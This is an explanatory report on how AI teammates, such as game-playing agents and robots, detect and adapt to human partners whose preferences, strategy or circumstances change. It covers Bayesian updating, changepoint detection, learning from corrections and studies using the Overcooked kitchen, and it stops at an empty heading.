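# How AI teammates adapt to people whose preferences change, and when they should speak up

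## What is a human-agent team, and why is a changing partner hard to work with?

A human-agent team consists of at least one person and one artificial agent who have their own roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model with tools. It has to work out what the person wants, mostly from their actions, and decide when a question or a warning is worth their attention. Both jobs get harder when the person changes partway through.

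Suppose a person and an agent fill soup orders in a small kitchen. The person loads the pots, and the agent fetches plates and serves. During the lunch rush, the person cares about speed and lets onions and dirty pans pile up on the counter. Around two o'clock, the person starts to care about tidiness and would rather serve a soup late than work in a mess, but doesn't tell the agent. The agent can see only that its partner has left a pot empty and is clearing the counter.

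That behaviour has at least four possible explanations. The person's preference, meaning what they value in the outcome or in how the work is done, may have changed. Or they may still want soups out fast but have changed their strategy, meaning their current way of doing the task, because they decided that clearing the counter is the quickest route to the next ten orders. Their ability may have changed, for example if they burnt a hand and now clear up because lifting a full pot hurts. Or they may have made a slip, reaching for the dishcloth out of habit when they meant to reach for an onion.

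Each of these causes calls for a different response. If the preference has changed, the agent should give up some speed and help clear. If only the strategy has changed, it should take over the pots so that the team keeps making soup. If the partner has a burnt hand, the agent should do the lifting until the hand heals, and after a slip it should carry on as before. An agent that reads every slip as a new preference will keep changing its behavior needlessly, and it will fail to adapt if it reads every new preference as a slip.

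Other papers make similar distinctions. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates why a person holds a goal from the steps they take to pursue it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that plans someone's busy week and has to tell lasting preferences from temporary constraints. The kitchen has temporary constraints too. If a health inspector were due at three, people would keep the counters spotless for an hour and then, quite possibly, let them get messy again.

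### Teammates and tools

This report takes its definition of a team from a 2022 review of "human-autonomy teaming" by Thomas O'Neill and colleagues. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) condenses that definition to interdependent collaboration between people and autonomous agents, with distinct roles and shared goals. O'Neill's group set a lower limit using a ten-level scale of automation, which runs from full manual control to a machine that decides everything. Up to level four, the machine at most offers options. At level five, it proposes a plan and carries it out once the person approves, and the reviewers counted machines from this level up as possible teammates. By that standard, an agent that proposes starting the next soup and does so once the cook agrees could be a teammate, while a kitchen timer is a tool.

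Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, object that the scale neglects the human side, and that the emphasis on what the machine can do crowds out the mutual support that makes a group a team. The objection is fair, since a kitchen agent could sit at level eight, act without asking anybody, and still be a poor teammate. For the problem of a changing partner, interdependence matters more than the level. Plates are useless without soup, so when one side changes how it works, the other has to change as well.

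Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference between automation and autonomy with a military pilot. The pilot uses an autopilot without a second thought, but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the pilot can predict and check the autopilot, whereas the drone has to help in situations that nobody spelled out beforehand. Lyons and colleagues add that the line between automation and autonomy depends on the observer, so people may disagree about whether the same machine is a tool or a teammate.

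Teams also change after they form. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier frameworks, including O'Neill's, for treating the team as fixed when its roles and goals keep changing.

### States, rewards and beliefs

A state describes the situation at one moment. In the kitchen, it includes what is in each pot, what is on the counter, and where everyone stands. An action is something a team member can do in that state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and it is the usual way to express a preference formally. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

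Suppose the person's reward is *a* points for each soup served, minus *b* points for each item left on the counter, and that *a* is 10 and *b* is 1 at noon, but *a* is 4 and *b* is 3 by two o'clock. Four items are on the counter, and there is time either to serve one soup or to clear all four items. At noon, serving earns 10 − 4 = 6 and clearing earns 0, so serving is better. At two o'clock, serving earns 4 − 12 = −8 and clearing still earns 0, so clearing is better. The best action changes because the person's preferences do, even though the state and the available actions are the same.

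The agent can't see *a* and *b*. What it can hold is a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to facts it cannot observe, and it can revise that belief with Bayes' rule:

P(preference | action) ∝ P(action | preference) × P(preference)

The new probability of a preference is proportional to its old probability times the chance that someone with that preference would have acted as the partner just did. Say the agent starts out 10% sure that its partner cares most about tidiness and 90% sure that the partner cares most about speed. Someone who cares most about tidiness would clear the counter four times in five, and someone who cares most about speed would clear it one time in five. The probability of tidiness rises to 31% after the agent sees its partner clear the counter once, 64% after the second time, and 88% after the third.

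That calculation assumes the preference stays fixed while the evidence comes in. Suppose the agent starts at even odds and watches ten soup-first choices during the lunch rush. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of speed by four, which brings them to about a million to one. When the person's preference changes, the agent needs ten clearings just to get back to even odds. The more it has learned about the old preference, the longer it takes to notice the new one, unless it allows for change from the start.

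A decision problem with hidden information of this kind is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the states, the actions, the reward function, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and what the agent observes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Because part of the state is hidden, the agent has to act on its belief about the state. It aims to maximize expected reward over time, often with later rewards counting for less. Asking the partner a question doesn't directly advance the task, but it can still be the best action because a more accurate belief leads to better choices later. The partner's preference can be modeled as a part of the hidden state that may change over time.

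A decentralised POMDP models several agents that each act on their own observations and share one reward. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses this model, as does much of the research on cooperative games. It suits a kitchen where everyone already knows what counts as success. The two o'clock problem is closer to what Mirsky and colleagues describe as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the person and the agent pursue the same reward but the agent doesn't initially know what it is.

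### Conventions and unfamiliar partners

Even a partner with a known and settled preference can be hard to work with, because there is often more than one good way to do the job. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players each choose one of four levers without conferring, and score only if they pick the same lever and it carries a prize. If only one lever carries a prize, any sensible pair will choose it. If two do, the players need a convention, which is one of several workable solutions and succeeds only if everybody follows it. In the kitchen, a soup takes three onions whoever is cooking, but whether people move around the counter clockwise is a convention. A person can switch direction because a trolley blocks the way, even though their preferences haven't changed.

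Some conventions exist before the work starts, and others form during play. As examples of the first kind, Chirra and colleagues mention pickup soccer, where players agree who goes in goal, and the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and often agree beforehand how to read hints. In self-play, a common training method, an agent practises with copies of itself, so it can settle on conventions that work perfectly with the copies but mean nothing to a stranger. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

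To do better, the agent needs some theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and predict what they will do. Carroll and colleagues describe an agent without it. A person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs onions. The best division of labour is for the person to turn round and fetch an onion while the agent serves the soup, but the person is plainly about to pick up a plate. An agent that expects its partner to play optimally heads for the plates too, so neither of them fills the pot.

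The same authors explain why such errors hurt more in cooperation than in competition. In their example of a competitive game, the program expects 3 points but gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it expects its partner to help it reach 8, but the partner does something else and both get 1, the worst possible result. An outdated model of the partner does the same damage as one that was wrong from the start, so a non-stationary partner, one whose preferences or strategy change during the interaction, is a problem even for an agent that understood the person correctly an hour ago.

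Ad hoc teamwork research studies how an agent can cooperate with partners it has not trained with. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) sets out the field's assumptions. The agent could not arrange roles or signals with its teammates beforehand. It cannot rewrite their policies, though its actions may influence what they do. All teammates share a common objective, even if they also have private ones. A standard method gives the agent a catalogue of partner types, such as "serves first" and "clears first", and a belief about which type it has met. This works well when the partner's type stays the same. The survey lists adapting to changes as a separate task. It also counts zero-shot coordination, in which all members receive identical rewards, as a special case of ad hoc teamwork.

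### Overcooked and what it leaves out

Much of this research uses a simulated kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players move cooks around a grid. Each player can move up, down, left or right, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of the cook. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 time steps. A player then puts the soup in a dish and delivers it, and both players receive 20 points.

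The difficulty comes from the layout. One of the five original layouts is so cramped that the players keep colliding, and another suits each player to a different job. In the third, they have to move around a ring. In the fourth, neither player can deliver a soup alone, and in the fifth, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around.

The game has large gaps as a test of working with people whose preferences change. Its score counts soups and ignores tidiness, so the two o'clock change in the example above could not show up in it. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) studies people's subjective preferences, but there too, both players earn a reward only when they deliver a dish.

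Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) identify another gap in *OvercookedV2*. Both players in the original game see the whole kitchen, so neither has anything to tell the other. They also note that without randomness, a pair could in principle succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Their new version limits how far each cook can see, hides the current recipe from some players and adds randomness. In some kitchens, partners must also work out how to signal to each other during play. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) adds orders with deadlines and lets the person and the agent talk by text or speech. Studying a change of mind requires a different set-up, such as the one in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), where a robot's human partner switches recipes partway through.

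### Telling, asking and trusting

Team members who can talk share information in two ways. An agent pushes information when it volunteers something, such as that the onions will run out after three more soups. It pulls information when it asks a question, such as whether the counter should be clear before the next order. Pushing makes sense when only the agent has the information, and pulling when only the person has it, but both interrupt someone who is busy. People can push information too. If the person had mentioned at two o'clock that the place should be kept clean, the agent would not have needed its four hypotheses.

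Talking also maintains a shared mental model, or matching expectations about the task and who will do what. If the person now expects help with the counter and the agent expects to keep serving, they no longer share a mental model, even if both are working hard.

Trust is an attitude, which Lyons and colleagues describe as a willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the soup to the agent. A cook with six orders waiting may rely on an agent without trusting it, and a cook who trusts it may still make the soup because they enjoy it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is, so Mirsky and colleagues (in the 2026 report) want designers to aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. Changing preferences make calibration harder. An agent that earned its partner's trust at noon by serving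 fast may deserve much less of it at two if the partner's preference has changed, even though the agent is as skilled as before.

### Where the field comes from

Berretta and colleagues trace research on human teams to the Hawthorne studies of the 1920s and 1930s, which were designed to measure the effect of physical working conditions but unexpectedly revealed the effect of group dynamics. Computer scientists came to study teams through mixed-initiative computing, in which either the person or the program can take the lead. A 1991 NASA report described an operator and an intelligent system as a team whose members actively cooperate. In 1997, Charles Rich and Candace Sidner proposed that agents that interact with people should follow the same principles as human collaboration. Work on adjustable autonomy addressed the practical question of when a system should act, ask, wait or hand back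 control.

Cooperation with strangers, known as ad hoc teamwork, became a field of its own a little later. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and a formal definition by Stone and colleagues in 2010, and extends the idea to language-model agents that meet with no shared training and no agreed way of communicating. Language-model agents now serve as conversational partners and, in the work of Chirra and colleagues, as programmers that write another player's policy as code. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since 2020 from controlled demonstrations towards applied work with higher stakes. Language models make it much easier for people and machines to communicate, but a partner whose preferences change is still hard to work with. Mirsky and colleagues caution in their 2026 report that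 an agent may give a plausible account of what a person intends without keeping that account consistent or revising it properly when new evidence comes in.

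## How can an agent tell that a person's preferences have changed?

Unless the person speaks up, an agent has to infer a change in what they want from a change in what they do. For that it needs a model linking the two. The standard one assumes that people usually pick the better action and sometimes don't:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_θ(s, a′))

Here *s* is the state, *a* is the action the person takes, and θ (theta) is their preference, such as the points they attach to soups and to clutter. Q_θ(s, a) is the total reward that someone with preference θ can expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person, so that the probabilities add up to one. β (beta) sets how reliably they pick the better action. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they pick the best action almost every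 time. Researchers call a person who chooses this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

In the soup kitchen, the noon preference made serving worth 6 points and clearing the counter 0. The two o'clock preference made serving worth −8 and left clearing at 0. If Q counts only the next round and β is 0.2, a person with the noon preference clears the counter 23% of the time, and one with the two o'clock preference does so 83% of the time. Rounding to 20% and 80% keeps the arithmetic simple. The β an agent assumes determines how badly a slip can mislead it. If β were 1, someone who wanted speed would clear the counter only about once in 400 rounds, so an agent that assumed this β would treat a single clearing as near proof that the preference had changed.

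To learn θ, the agent multiplies its prior belief by the probability of each choice it has watched:

P(θ | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, θ)

As in the lunch-rush example, each round of soup multiplies the odds in favour of speed by four, and each cleared round divides them by four. Eight rounds of soup take the agent from even odds to 65,536 to 1, and it takes eight cleared rounds to return to even. The formula pools evidence from the whole day because it treats θ as constant all day. If θ is constant, a few clearings after eight rounds of soup are most likely slips.

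### Building in a chance of change

The simplest repair is to suppose that the preference may flip between rounds with some small probability *h*, the hazard rate. The agent then does two things each round. First it lets its old belief go slightly stale. If *b* is its probability that the person wants speed, it replaces *b* with

b′ = (1 − h) × b + h × (1 − b)

because a person who wants speed now either wanted it before and still does, or wanted tidiness and has just switched. Then it applies Bayes' rule to b′ as usual.

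Take *h* to be 5%. After several rounds of soup the belief in speed settles at about 0.98, and it stays there however long the lunch rush lasts. Before each round the agent can never be more than 95% sure, since there is always one chance in twenty that the person has just changed their mind. Now the person clears the counter. The stale belief is 0.935, and Bayes' rule gives

b = (0.2 × 0.935) / (0.2 × 0.935 + 0.8 × 0.065) ≈ 0.78

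A second cleared round takes the belief to 0.43, which puts tidiness slightly ahead. The table repeats the calculation for other hazard rates.

| Assumed chance of change per round | Belief in speed after eight rounds of soup | After one cleared round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99998 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
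| 20% | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

But a single slip also moves the belief. At 5%, one absent-minded clearing lowers it from 0.98 to 0.78, and it takes three more rounds of soup to recover. Even someone who wants only speed clears up in one round out of five, so two clearings in a row will happen by chance after about thirty rounds on average. An agent that abandons the soup whenever its belief in speed drops below one half would then do so even though the person's preferences hadn't changed.

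*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) derives the same rule for decisions between two alternatives. It finds that the trade-off between steadiness and quick detection eases as each observation provides stronger evidence. This suggests an agent may gain more from finding actions that clearly reveal a person's preferences than from adjusting *h*.

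The agent still needs a value for *h*. In one of their experiments, Glaze and colleagues showed people a star on a screen and asked which of two triangles had produced it. The source switched at a rate that varied between blocks, and participants weren't told the rate. They adapted to it over hundreds of trials, though imperfectly. A cook who changes their mind once a shift gives an agent only one example a day, so in practice *h* will often be a guess, and the table shows how much depends on it. Using a constant *h* also ignores the possibility that the person is changing because of what the agent does.

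### Forgetting, changepoints and drift

A cruder fix is to discount old evidence. Each round of soup counts as one unit of evidence for speed, which multiplies the odds by four, and each round of clearing up counts as one unit against, which divides them by four. The agent keeps only a fraction of its running total before adding the newest unit. If it keeps two thirds, the total levels off at three units after many rounds of soup, or odds of 64 to 1. One clearing then cuts the belief in speed to 0.80 and a second cuts it to 0.39, much like the 5% model. If it keeps nine tenths, the total levels off at ten units, or about a million to one, and the person has to clear up seven times in a row before the belief in speed falls below 0.5.

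Forgetting can approximate the correct calculation, but someone has to tune the fraction to the strength of the evidence. Glaze and colleagues found more generally that a leaky total approximates the correct rule well when evidence is weak, but a plain running total with a ceiling does better when evidence is strong. The same tuning problem arises when a language model has to weigh an old message in a long chat history.

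Neither method estimates when the change happened. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a way to do this as the data arrive. The agent keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of rounds since the last change. When a new action arrives, the agent scores each run length by how well the earlier actions in that run predicted the new one. The run length then either grows by one or, with a probability given by the hazard function, resets to zero. This probability can depend on the run length. If lunch rushes last about two hours, a change is unlikely after twenty minutes and very likely after two hours.

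This method works even if the agent doesn't know in advance how a tidy person behaves. Suppose the agent only estimates how often its partner clears up, and starts by treating every rate as equally likely. After eight rounds of soup with no clearing, the chance that the partner clears up next is one in ten if their preference hasn't changed, and one in two if it has just changed. The first clearing therefore favours a change by 5 to 1. The second multiplies those odds by 3.7 and the third by 3. But the prior odds are 19 to 1 against a change at that exact moment. Leaving aside changes at other moments, the two possibilities are about equally likely after two clearings, and a change is favoured by roughly 3 to 1 after three. The agent detects the change about a round later than one that knew the two types in advance.

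In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a pair of simulated robot arms sharing a small table. The second arm followed a script and switched behaviour once. Its four possible behaviours were helping, racing for the object, blocking the way and barely moving. After the switch, a controller that ignored it averaged 2.34 collisions per episode, compared with 1.11 with detection. Any approach within ten centimetres counted as a collision.

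All the detectors caught every switch within five time steps, but some were faster. Within three steps, or 150 milliseconds, the learned belief tracker that Naik and colleagues propose caught 86% of switches, and Adams and MacKay's method caught 58%. Adams and MacKay's method may be better than this result suggests, because it had to work from the prediction errors of a neural network that caught only 33% by itself. Collisions were similar for every detector, between 0.99 and 1.29 per episode, so the difference in speed mattered less than the percentages suggest. The switch from helper to competitor was the hardest to detect because both reach for the object in a similar way. The test used scripted partners instead of people, who are unlikely to switch as cleanly.

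Adams and MacKay assume that behaviour before a change has no bearing on behaviour after it. In a kitchen, that assumption discards useful information, because vegetables chopped for a salad can also go into a stew. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* keeps several subsets of the person's past actions and compares them with a bank of known ways to cook 30 recipes. As long as at least one subset fits a recipe, the robot assumes no change. When none fits, it infers a switch and looks for past actions that could belong to a new recipe, dropping the most specialised actions first. It then does steps that many recipes share, leaving the person to do the steps that show which recipe they have chosen.

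In simulation, this robot identified the new recipe sooner than a Bayesian filter with a built-in chance of change, even when the simulated cook got one step in ten wrong. In a demonstration with a physical robot, a researcher switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot recognized the change when the yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while the filter had trouble doing so until the last step. The robot may have been faster because it remembered more than the filter or because it steered its partner towards steps that would reveal the goal, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The robot also needs a complete list of goals, and it assumes that the two sides take turns and never repeat an action.

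Preferences can also slide. The cook might care a little more about the counter every half hour, with no moment at which anything flipped. A Kalman filter suits this case. It treats the preference as a number that takes a small random step between observations:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + m_t

The random step m_t, or process noise, keeps the agent from becoming overconfident in its estimate. Without it, the fiftieth observation moves the estimate by only about a fiftieth of the gap between what the agent expected and what it saw. If each observation has a noise variance of 1 and the random step has a variance of 0.1, each new observation continues to close about 27% of the gap. Such a filter makes up about 60% of the difference in the three rounds after a sudden change, which is slow, but its pace is about right for preferences that change gradually.

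### What a push tells a robot

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, used this filter for a different kind of evidence. Their robot carries a cup of coffee, and the person can take hold of the arm and move it. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the path, such as its distance from a laptop, and θ holds the weights. The standard update after a push is

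new estimate of θ = old estimate + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the original path)

where α is a learning rate. Say the push raises the laptop-distance feature by 0.4 and, because a table stands nearby, the table-distance feature by 0.3. With α at 0.5, the weights rise by 0.2 and 0.15. The robot now avoids the table as well, though the person may not mind coffee over the table at all.

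The rule assumes that the corrected path is better than the original, that the robot's model already includes every feature the person cares about, and that θ is fixed. It has no way to mark an old correction as out of date, so a person who changes their mind has to push the robot back one correction at a time. Losey and O'Malley's filter replaces α with a gain that depends on the robot's uncertainty about each weight, which can be low for the laptop and high for the table. Their filter includes process noise, but they meant it for people who don't quite know what they want. They describe preferences as "noisily constant", which allows for small fluctuations but not for a change of mind.

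A second mistake is to interpret each physical correction separately. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), nine people pushed two robot arms to correct them as they carried a full grocery bag to the wrong spot. People could move only one arm at a time, so the first push always squeezed or stretched the bag a little and the next one fixed that. The robot had to infer which of three reward functions the person had in mind. It was right 82% of the time when it interpreted the pushes as a sequence, but only 31% of the time, no better than guessing, when it interpreted them one by one. An agent looking for changes in preference could mistake one steady preference for a change of mind in the same way, because the first push suggests that the person doesn't care about the bag and the second suggests that they do.

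*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it put blocks into holes. A model with seven features of the robot's motion predicted interventions better than one that used only the noisy-choice measure of how good the motion was. People seem to react to a movement's history and whether it looks as they expected, as well as its efficiency. The timing of a correction also helped to infer the goal from the first moment of contact, unless the data included corrections made at the very end. Timing added nothing once the person had let go of the gripper, because the gripper was almost on the target by then.

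*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns each of 876 of these corrections into comparisons. The corrected motion is treated as better than the motion it replaced, and the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse in the moments before the person stepped in. Comparisons from after the intervention were good for identifying the goal, while those from before it were good for predicting when the person would intervene, with an average error of roughly a second. A model that used both kinds of comparison did well on both tasks, including for people it had not seen in training.

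An agent could use such forecasts to detect a change in preferences. If a person keeps intervening when the old model predicts that they would be content, that model may be out of date. This is a conjecture, since both papers used recorded data in which the goal stayed the same throughout each trial. Wang and colleagues also report that in their earlier study people intervened sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent, so an early intervention may reflect someone's opinion of the robot more than their preference about the blocks.

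Another weakness of a push on the arm is that it changes many things at once. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also lengthens the path and shifts the arm's posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose letting the person rearrange the scene instead, until the robot's original motion is acceptable. If the person slides the laptop out of the way, only the laptop can explain the edit. In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop but only the laptop mattered. None of the models identified the laptop as the cause from corrections to the robot's path, but one did from edits to the scene. Ngui and colleagues produced all the corrections themselves, so it is unknown whether ordinary users would be willing to rearrange a scene. The idea is attractive for a partner whose preferences change, because an edit that isolates one object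 also shows which part of an old preference has changed.

### When chess players change roles

These experiments give the person a goal and check whether the machine can identify it. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that let people change their minds freely and asked them about it afterwards. In the study, 21 members of a chess club played hand-and-brain chess with an AI partner. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which knight to move and where. Players chose their role on every turn. Their partner was Maia, a chess engine that imitates human play, set to play at the level of an intermediate club player, mistakes included.

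Over 1,167 moves, the players switched roles 405 times. Before a switch, their gaze was spread more widely over the board, but the position was no more critical than usual, at least by a standard measure of how much is at stake. The moves after a switch were worse, with an expected loss about 29% higher. Switching may have distracted the players, or they may have switched because they were already struggling.

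Nargund and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict switches. It scored 0.56 on a measure where guessing would score 0.39. About half the switches it predicted didn't happen, and it missed 44% of those that did. They say gaze contributed strongly, but their own comparison suggests the board position mattered more. A model given only the position scored 0.51, and one given only gaze and timing scored 0.42. An agent that reassigned work based on these predictions would be a nuisance. They suggest using the predictions to offer the person another division of labour, which seems about as much as this accuracy justifies.

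The interviews are more instructive. Some players took the hand role when they faced too many options and wanted the AI to narrow them down. One began restricting the AI's choices after an early move lost a knight. Another took the hand role when the right piece was obvious, to see whether the AI would notice that the piece was under attack. When time was short, one player leaned towards the hand role and another towards the brain role. As far as anyone reported, they all still wanted to win, but the difficulty, the time left or their opinion of the AI had changed. The player who was testing the AI is a particular problem for the noisy-choice model, because an agent using it will mistake the test for a preference for the hand role unless Q includes the value of what the player learns.

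### What behaviour leaves open

An agent using Bayes' rule can distinguish between two explanations for a person's behavior only if they predict different actions. Suppose one cook has come to like a tidy counter, while another cares only about making soup but is expecting a health inspector. Before the inspection, both clear the counter 80% of the time. Each clearing multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so even a hundred clearings leave the odds unchanged. The agent can tell the explanations apart after the inspector leaves, when only the cook who likes a tidy counter keeps clearing it.

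A good change detector can similarly mistake a new circumstance for a changed preference. *I've Changed My Mind* opens with a mason who stops laying bricks in a rainstorm and goes indoors to put up drywall. The robot should now fetch drywall screws, and it will if it treats the rain as a change of goal. But the mason presumably still wants to finish the brick wall. A robot that has recorded a lasting loss of interest in bricks will be unprepared to help with them when the rain stops.

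The remaining possibility is that the agent's model leaves out whatever the person is responding to. Suppose the dirty pans are next to a gas burner and the cook is worried about fire. The agent's model includes only soup and clutter, so tidiness is its best explanation for moving the pans away. It will then tidy the far end of the counter too, where there is no flame. Wang and colleagues describe a safeguard that Bobu and colleagues devised, called situational confidence, in which the robot gives a correction less weight when none of its current hypotheses explains the correction well. The safeguard wouldn't help here, because moving pans away from a burner looks just like tidying, and the agent would be confident in the wrong explanation.

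To tell which explanation is right, the agent needs a situation in which they predict different behavior. It can wait for one, such as the inspector's departure, or arrange one, for example by leaving a dirty pan well away from the flame and seeing whether the cook deals with it. Asking the cook would be quicker, if the cook can spare the attention.

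## How do game-playing agents adjust to an unfamiliar partner during play?

Players of a fast game rarely have time to answer questions, so an agent that meets a new partner in *Overcooked* has to learn from what the partner does, usually within a few minutes. How well it adapts depends largely on which partners it trained with.

### Practising with a copy

Self-play trains an agent to maximise the score it earns alongside a copy of itself. Suppose both copies start moving clockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen. If one then tries going anticlockwise, they collide and score lower, so training discourages it. By the end of training, the agent has hardly any experience with partners who go anticlockwise, so it acts as if every partner will go clockwise.

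When Carroll and colleagues paired such agents with people, the agents kept bumping into the people until they gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. An agent would wait for the person to serve soup from that pot while the person was filling the other.

To fix this, Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing with each other, trained a model to imitate them, and trained an agent to play with that model. In a study with 60 people, this agent outscored the self-play agents in three of the five layouts and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. They suspect this is because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the imitation model could not do.

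### Practising with many partners

Collecting human games is slow and expensive. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced them with a population of self-play agents and copies saved earlier in their training, which play like less skilled partners. The agent now maximises its average score over the whole population:

average of S(π, partner) over all partners in the population

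With people, this method, called fictitious co-play, scored higher than both self-play and training with an imitation of human play.

Later work made the populations more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a way to train partners whose conventions clash. In a test with 25 people in the ring kitchen, an agent trained this way was the only one of four to score above 3.25, the average with an expert human partner.

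The partners an agent practises with can follow different conventions and still all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every agent trained to maximize the score makes onion soup. An agent that has practised only with these agents will disrupt the plans of someone who dislikes onions and is making tomato soup. The paper's solution, hidden-utility self-play, gives practice partners private rewards, such as a reward for picking up tomatoes.

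Population training doesn't necessarily teach an agent to adapt, though. Suppose half the partners go round the ring clockwise and half anticlockwise. An agent scores 10 points if it goes the same way as its partner and 0 otherwise. If it stays put and passes onions over the counter, it scores 8 whatever the partner does. The agent loses 3 points in the time it takes to work out which way the partner is going, so matching the partner scores only 7. The agent will therefore learn to pass onions, and it will score well with every partner while ignoring what they do.

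In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent scored highest of the six that 73 people played with, and got the best ratings for adaptability. With a well-trained partner, it drops its onion in the nearest pot and leaves the partner to add another. With a poorly trained one, it goes to the pot that needs a single onion, so that at least one soup gets cooked. But Zhang and colleagues found that its internal state reflects a partner's broad level of skill more than what that partner is about to do. Such an agent could easily miss a change of mind in a cook whose skill stays the same.

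### A running guess about strategy

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that revises its belief about what type of partner it has after every action.

Training starts from recordings of 500 to 700 games between simulated agents. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns to compress 50 time steps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers. It predicts the player's next 50 actions from those numbers and the current state of the kitchen. Players who behave alike get similar numbers, which a clustering algorithm uses to sort them into types. The algorithm found 11 types in one kitchen.

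Because the network can predict what each type of partner would do, it can also simulate one. Before every practice game, the training program picks a type, generates a partner of that type, and gives the agent the type's label. The agent learns a different way of playing for each label.

With a new partner there is no label, so the agent starts by giving all *K* types equal weight. Each time the partner takes an action *a*, the agent updates the weight *w* of every type *c* in two steps:

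v_c ∝ w_c × P_c(a)^η

new w_c = (1 − α) × v_c + α / K

P_c(a) is the probability of action *a* under type *c*, and η (eta) sets how much a single action counts. The agent then plays the response it learned for the type with the most weight.

If η were 1, the first step would be Bayes' rule. The second step serves the same purpose as the hazard rate, the assumed chance that the partner has just changed. It spreads a fraction α of the total weight equally across all types, so the agent never rules any of them out. In the published settings, η is 0.2 and α is 0.4. With 11 types, this keeps each type's weight between about 4% and 64%. The agent never becomes sure of its partner's type, but it only needs to know which type has the most weight.

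This updating rule, known as fixed share, comes with a mathematical guarantee. Imagine a rival predictor that knows in hindsight which type best fits each stretch of the game. If the best type changes *m* − 1 times in *T* steps, and α is well chosen, the agent's extra prediction error compared with that rival grows no faster than

√(T × (m ln K + m ln(T/m)))

When changes are rare, the extra error per step shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. The guarantee covers predictions of the partner's actions but not the number of soups the team serves, because an agent can predict its partner correctly and still have learned a poor response.

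The researchers tested the rule by swapping one simulated partner for another with different preferences halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step failed to update its belief about its partner and scored lower in the second half.

In one study, 119 people played a four-minute game with each of three agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both an ordinary population-trained agent and an agent that had practised with generated partners but hadn't sorted them into types. People also rated TALENTS above the ordinary agent for trust and for how fluently the team worked.

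Those scores don't show how much the running guess contributed, because nobody played with a version that had it switched off. A test with simulated partners gives some idea. TALENTS scored 866 with 11 types and about three quarters of that, 651, with only one type, which leaves it unable to tell partners apart. It scored 620 with four types and 649 with 16, so distinguishing more types doesn't always help.

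### Recent games as context

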